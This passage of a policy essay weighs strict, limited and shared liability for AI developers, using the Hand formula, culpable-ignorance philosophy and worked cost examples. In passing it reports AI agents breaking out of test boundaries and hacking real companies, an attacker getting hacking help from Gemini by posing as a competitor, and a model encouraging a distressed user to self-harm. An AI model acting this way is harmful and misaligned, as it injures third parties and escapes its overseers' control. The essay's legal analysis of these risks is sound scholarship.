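In autumn 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents. Civil liability would fit the test incidents fairly well, since it can be based on carelessness or require no fault at all. Criminal liability would be harder to apply because American hacking law generally requires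 intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-ins. Congress would have to create an offence that a company could commit by failing to contain its agents, and specify which warnings, such as those OpenAI's staff had before the Hugging Face intrusion, should put the company on notice.

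## Should developers be held to the environment as it is?

Courts and legislators disagree about what a developer must foresee, partly because they disagree about whether a developer can limit its responsibility by stating its assumptions. There are three main views. On the strict view, the developer is responsible for harm under actual deployment conditions, whatever conditions it assumed. On the limited view, it is responsible for much less, because other people decide what to do with its model. On the shared view, each assumption is assigned to a named party, who is responsible if it fails.

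### The strict view

The developer chooses the assumptions in its safety argument, knows more about the model than anyone else, and makes money from releasing it. It can also often reduce the risk with the least effort, because it can fix a weakness once, whereas thousands of hospitals and banks would each have to defend themselves against people who exploit it.

Some supporters of this view want strict liability for the most advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions. The usual reason, given in Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, is that a serious risk can remain even when everyone takes reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies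 Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says, "We can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care."

*Catastrophic Liability* extends the argument to misuse by comparing AI with nuclear power. Nuclear operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and the paper concludes that AI companies should stay responsible for downstream harm "even if misused by others". The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, because an operator with adequate security would not be liable under the rule the paper describes. That rule is closer to a duty of care than to strict liability.

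The most detailed criticism is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School. He prefers ordinary negligence law, under which a developer pays only if it was careless. Weil objects that negligence law looks for a precaution the developer should have taken, and there may be none if a model behaves in a way nobody could have predicted. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless, just as a drug company is careless if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to take. He found no AI company that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable; the companies say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

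Strict liability also works badly for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the developer |
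|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society. But a strictly liable developer that cares only about money will choose the basic programme, because it costs the developer $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

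Ramakrishnan expects negligence law to do better, because a developer that takes enough care can escape liability altogether, but his own figures only partly support this. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would comply, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If they required the comprehensive programme, it would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance would help only up to a point, since the Future of Life Institute itself describes harms that no insurer could absorb. In 2024, Ramakrishnan suggested that regulating AI in advance might be premature and that negligence and similar claims should govern it for now. He now thinks developers should also have legal duties to investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt.

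### The limited view

In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety questions rarely have an answer until somebody specifies how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures people to a fake website. The email is ordinary, and the harmful part is the website, which isn't in the model's input. Developers could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails at all.

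They make the same point about biology. A terrorist would need help with culturing cells and obtaining materials, but most of their questions would be about synthetic biology in general. Most defences should therefore be placed where attackers use the model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous sites.

Supporters of the limited view also stress that the misuser acts freely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting "the liberty of actors who are not directly responsible for the harm", a passage that Downes quotes and disagrees with. The AI researcher Andrew Ng goes further and would allow liability only for specific applications, not for the underlying models. Ramakrishnan finds it indefensible to say that developers owe nothing for misuse, but he agrees that a general rule of strict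 liability for misuse would go too far. For example, he doesn't think the developer should pay if a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a digital wallet.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that developers should, morally speaking, bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, though they think the law has no tool to enforce this. They accept that a model should refuse to produce some things whatever the context, such as child sexual abuse material. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another example, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They now say that refusing to make any nude images is an acceptable tradeoff, but refusing to write any emails is not.

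That correction helps their critics, because it shows that a model's ignorance of context doesn't settle the matter. A developer must still compare the harm that a refusal prevents with the good uses it blocks. Cullen O'Keefe argues similarly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements in favour of either are unhelpful. One reader of AI Snake Oil, a law teacher, noted that people can misuse planes and medicines too, but regulators still require these products to be safe in ordinary and even slightly careless use. Another reader asked about a model that acts maliciously without any request from its user, as the agents in the 2026 tests have since done.

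The argument from missing context has also weakened since 2024. An agent that builds the fake website, sends the emails and collects the passwords has information about the whole scheme, which a chatbot that writes one email lacks. Developers can also gather context themselves. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who users are and where they work, because that information is harder to fake than a story typed into a chat. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say misuse is much easier to identify by reviewing an account's many past requests than by judging each one as it arrives. If so, a developer that hosts its own model has less excuse for failing to detect an attack in its fourth week than in its first minute.

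### The shared view

Safety engineers have long dealt with components whose makers don't know exactly how customers will use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it must limit its force, because frail people may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important precaution may be to let maintenance staff disable its autonomy before they approach. They also describe an electric car motor that customers might fit to every wheel or only to the rear ones. A supplier could try to assess the motor for every arrangement, but in McDermid and colleagues' experience this is harder than assessing one actual car.

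They want engineers to be able to trace the connections between what a developer knows about a model and what a deployer needs to know about its own product, and they consider this fundamental to allocating responsibility. One way to put it into practice is to give each assumption an owner with four duties. Take the assumption that few conversations will exceed 50 messages:

- The owner discloses it, so that a deployer knows that nobody has tested longer conversations.
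- The owner justifies it with records of how people use the product.
- The owner monitors it by counting the conversations that run longer.
- The owner revises it, by testing longer conversations or ending them sooner, if the count rises too far.

A deployer could be responsible for this assumption if it controls the length of conversations, but a user in distress or a stranger whom the user harms could not. Nobody controls whether some assumptions hold, such as that attackers are novices, but these still need someone responsible who will notice when they become false and can restrict or withdraw the model.

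The shared view's weakness is that a powerful developer could use contracts to make small customers the owners of its most doubtful assumptions. Disclosure might also fail. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that Europe's reporting duty has important limits, which could leave incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion unreported. A company should therefore count as an assumption's owner only if it has real power over that assumption, not just because it signed a contract accepting it. The companies' agreement about who owns what should affect only how they split the victim's compensation, not the amount.

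### One safeguard, two sets of users

The test that weighs a precaution's burden against the harm it would prevent is best known from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier after a tug's crew adjusted the barge's ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the owner's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was on board to notice the leak and call for help.

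Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, the barge owner is liable if B < PL, where B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability that the barge will break away, and L is the resulting injury. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, so the owner could recover only two thirds of the loss from the sinking, one third from each of the two companies involved in the tug's work.

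Now take an invented AI safeguard that costs $5 million and could help to prevent a $1 billion loss. If the developer assumes that its users are honest, the safeguard lowers the chance of the loss by only 0.1 percentage points:

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

This is less than $5 million, so the developer may leave the safeguard out. With real users, some of whom are not honest, the safeguard lowers the chance by one percentage point:

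0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

The developer now has a duty to add the safeguard. The model, the safeguard and the possible loss are the same in both calculations, so the assumption about users alone reverses the verdict. A developer that isn't sure which figure is right can't simply choose the lower one. If it thinks there is a chance q that the higher figure is right, the safeguard is worth (1 + 9q) million dollars on average, which exceeds $5 million once q is above about 44%.

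The formula doesn't specify which users to count, but Hand applied it to the harbour as it was that week, crowded and busy with wartime traffic during short January days. He also thought the owner should have expected that, in the haste, other people "might not" do their work "with adequate care". An owner who had assumed a quiet harbour and careful neighbours would have lost. So even without strict liability, ordinary negligence law already makes developers answerable for the parts of the real environment that a reasonable developer would expect. *Larsen*, the Corvair case, applied the same idea to car crashes.

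Hand was writing about carelessness, though, not crime, and some criminals will switch to another model. Suppose the safeguard would prevent $10 million of harm, all from attackers, but 60% of that harm happens anyway because they use a competitor's model. The safeguard then prevents only $4 million of harm, less than its $5 million cost, so the developer may leave it out. The competitor can make the same argument. Yet if their models are equally weak and both add the safeguard, they spend $10 million and prevent $20 million of harm, whereas they prevent nothing if each waits for the other. Applying the rule to one developer at a time can therefore excuse both, which is a good reason to set a common standard for the industry.

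### When the developer did not know

A developer may not know how its real users behave. The philosopher Holly Smith examined this kind of excuse in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving the baby too much oxygen. He would have known about the danger if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls the earlier failure to learn the "benighting act" and separates it from the harmful act that the doctor later commits in ignorance. It is easy to blame him for not reading the journal, but harder to say whether he also deserves blame for the injury, because by then he was doing what he thought was best for the baby.

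Skipping a test before releasing a model is a similar failure to learn. Suppose two developers skip the same test and release equally weak models, but attackers find the weakness in only one. Both developers made the same bad decision, so they seem to deserve the same blame, though only one has victims to compensate. This supports basing a developer's blame on its decision about testing, and the compensation it owes on the harm. It also means regulators shouldn't wait for an accident before criticising a missing test.

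In *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), Michael Zimmerman argues that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance. For that, the ignorance must result from something they did while believing it was wrong. Few engineers who leave out a test believe they are doing wrong. If Zimmerman is right, most of them deserve little blame, however much harm follows.

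His argument is a good reason for restraint in blaming individual employees, but a much weaker one for restraint in blaming the company. A court can find a company negligent without finding that anyone felt guilty, and a company can set up procedures to discover what its staff don't know. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get past a test boundary about six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, so someone there could have known of the risk.

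A developer that deliberately avoids learning about a risk is more at fault than one that forgets to check for it. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor describe why AI developers might be tempted to do the same. If developers build the strongest hacking tools they can and find that their model helps, they may have no way to prevent that use and would have to admit that they knew. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is "much better for them to not find out in the first place". Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer skipped a test for this reason or for lack of time, so a developer should have to record its reasons when it decides to leave out a test.

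### Many hands

Even when a company should have known, it can be hard to say which people in it are responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that no single one seems responsible for the result. People often respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both responses obscure what particular people did. He would instead apply the usual tests of blame (causation, foresight and choice) to each official.

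Thompson doesn't excuse senior officials who were unaware of a particular mistake if they should have realised that mistakes of that kind were likely. An AI executive who had never heard of a faulty network setting could therefore be responsible for running dangerous tests without anyone checking the network. Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. A developer that points to a competitor's weaker model is making a similar excuse. The competitor's model may reduce what a safeguard can achieve, as in the calculation above, but the developer still supplied the help.

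Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Among other remedies, she recommended considering strict liability for defective consumer software, so that victims would not have to work out who in a large team had made the error. Naming an owner for each assumption addresses the same problem earlier, while someone can still prevent the accident. The two remedies are compatible because a company can owe the victim compensation whichever employee was at fault and still need a particular employee to check each assumption.

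### Would liability discourage testing?

When a test reveals a danger that a developer might otherwise have overlooked, the developer can't plausibly claim that it didn't foresee the danger. Ramakrishnan explains that test records also help claimants prove that the product caused their injuries, and may expose the company to punitive damages for ignoring a known risk. Other industries have the same disincentive to test, but regulators can often require them to do so. He considers the problem especially serious for AI because society relies so heavily on developers themselves to discover what can go wrong.

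Some invented figures show how this could make ignorance cheaper. A test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw that costs $8 million to fix. If the developer doesn't test and the flaw exists, it expects to pay $5 million in compensation. If it finds the flaw and leaves it, it expects to pay $25 million, because a jury will punish it. A developer that tests will therefore fix whatever it finds, at an expected cost of

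$1 million + 0.20 × $8 million = $2.6 million

while a developer that doesn't test expects to pay only 0.20 × $5 million, or $1 million.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of this problem. A developer that has to pay whether or not it was careless may as well find out what is wrong, but evidence of bad conduct would still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more costly to the developer. A company might even release a model's weights partly so that nobody could prove which model an attacker had used. Under negligence law, the company would at least risk being found careless for releasing them.

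A better remedy is to make it more expensive for developers not to test. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages for developers that injure someone and either had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose such harm or had not employed independent evaluators. In the example, an extra $15 million would raise the expected cost of not testing to 0.20 × $20 million, or $4 million, so testing would become the cheaper choice. Courts can already do something similar by treating a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, as Lawfare explains. Following a weak industry standard isn't a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo.

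These remedies may still be too weak, as Ramakrishnan admits, because developers will always have some reason to avoid bad news. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want outsiders to lead red teaming because they don't have to defend the product afterwards. Both proposals require outsiders to have enough access, which developers now mostly grant voluntarily. The objection is therefore a strong argument for compulsory independent testing but a weak one for excusing developers from liability, since that would most help the companies that had done the least to look for problems.

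### Refusals and small developers

Liability could also make models refuse too much. Suppose a model's answers about medicine doses are worth $1 million a year to users, earn the developer $100,000 and lead to $300,000 of harm when people use them to hurt themselves. Society gains from the answers, but under strict liability the developer loses $200,000 by giving them, so it will make the model refuse. Weil has proposed subsidies for useful kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change this decision, because the developer could refuse, keep the subsidy and still save the $200,000.

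Under negligence law, a court would count the value of the answers in the developer's favour, because refusals are part of a safeguard's burden, B. If the $5 million safeguard above also blocked honest requests worth $6 million, its total cost would be $11 million and the developer would not have to adopt it, even with real users. The developer might then owe a more precise safeguard, such as an identity check that lets doctors and nurses through, though such checks exclude people who have no institution behind them and require everyone to give up some privacy.

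The last objection is that liability favours large firms, which can afford lawyers and tests. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) attributes a version of this objection to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argues that different rules in every state would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. That is a good argument for having one set of rules, but a weaker one for having none. The negligence test already takes scale into account. If a small developer had a twentieth of the users, and the risk fell in proportion, the safeguard would prevent only $500,000 of harm and the developer would not have to adopt it. But a small developer with a very dangerous model should not be held to a lower standard, because one attacker may be enough to cause the harm. Very small firms also have an advantage under any liability rule, since they have little to lose if they go bankrupt.

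### The three views applied

Three cases show the differences. In the first, an attacker pretends to be in a hacking competition and gets help from a hosted model for several weeks, as Google reported of Gemini. In this invented version, the attacker then causes a company $10 million of damage. In the second, an adult in distress talks for months with a companion app, which one company has built on another's model, and the model encourages him to hurt himself. The third is the Irregular incident, a testing accident in which a contractor's supposedly isolated machines were online and Claude attacked a real company.

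| Case | Strict view | Limited view | Shared view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who lies | Developer pays, and can try to recover the money from the attacker | Attacker pays; developer pays only if it left out a worthwhile safeguard | Developer owns the assumption that users tell the truth, and must watch for signs that they don't |
| User in distress | Developer pays, whatever the app company did | App company answers first, because it knows the user | Depends on who accepted the assumption about long conversations, and with what information |
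| Testing accident | Developer pays, because it supplied the model without its usual filters | Contractor answers first, because it controlled the machines | Each party answers for the check it had accepted or neglected |

The views differ most about the attacker. If Google's safeguards were as good as anyone could reasonably expect, supporters of the strict view would still make it pay the $10 million, while supporters of the limited view would leave the loss with the victim, a company that may never find its attacker. On the shared view, the developer has a fair excuse for believing a plausible story once, but the excuse weakens as the attack goes on and the account's records begin to contradict the story. This seems the best of the three answers because it requires something the developer can do. The victim still gets nothing if the developer did everything right, and only strict liability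 or insurance would fix that.

The user in distress is a hard case for the limited view because he isn't misusing anything, so the argument about a misuser's free choice doesn't apply. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say that studying models makes sense for harms such as relying too much on flawed medical advice. The app company may know the user's age and history, but only the developer may know that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. If the developer disclosed this and the app company went ahead without limits, most of the blame moves to the app company, but the blame stays with the developer if it said nothing, perhaps because it had never tested long conversations. The Raines' lawsuit is simpler in this respect because OpenAI both built the model and ran the chatbot.

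Nobody misused the model in the testing accident either. The three views come closest to agreeing here, because Anthropic trained the model, supplied it without filters and could have checked the connection. They disagree mainly about Irregular's share of the responsibility. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law can cover a model that escapes during testing, whereas product liability may not, since nobody has sold the model. But negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses, which may be most of what the attacked company suffered. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to prevent AI agents from doing what would be a serious crime if a person did it, and that they let a jury infer carelessness from such behaviour alone. The attacked company could then claim its losses without first finding out whether Anthropic or Irregular had misunderstood the other about the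 internet connection, and the two companies could settle their shares afterwards.
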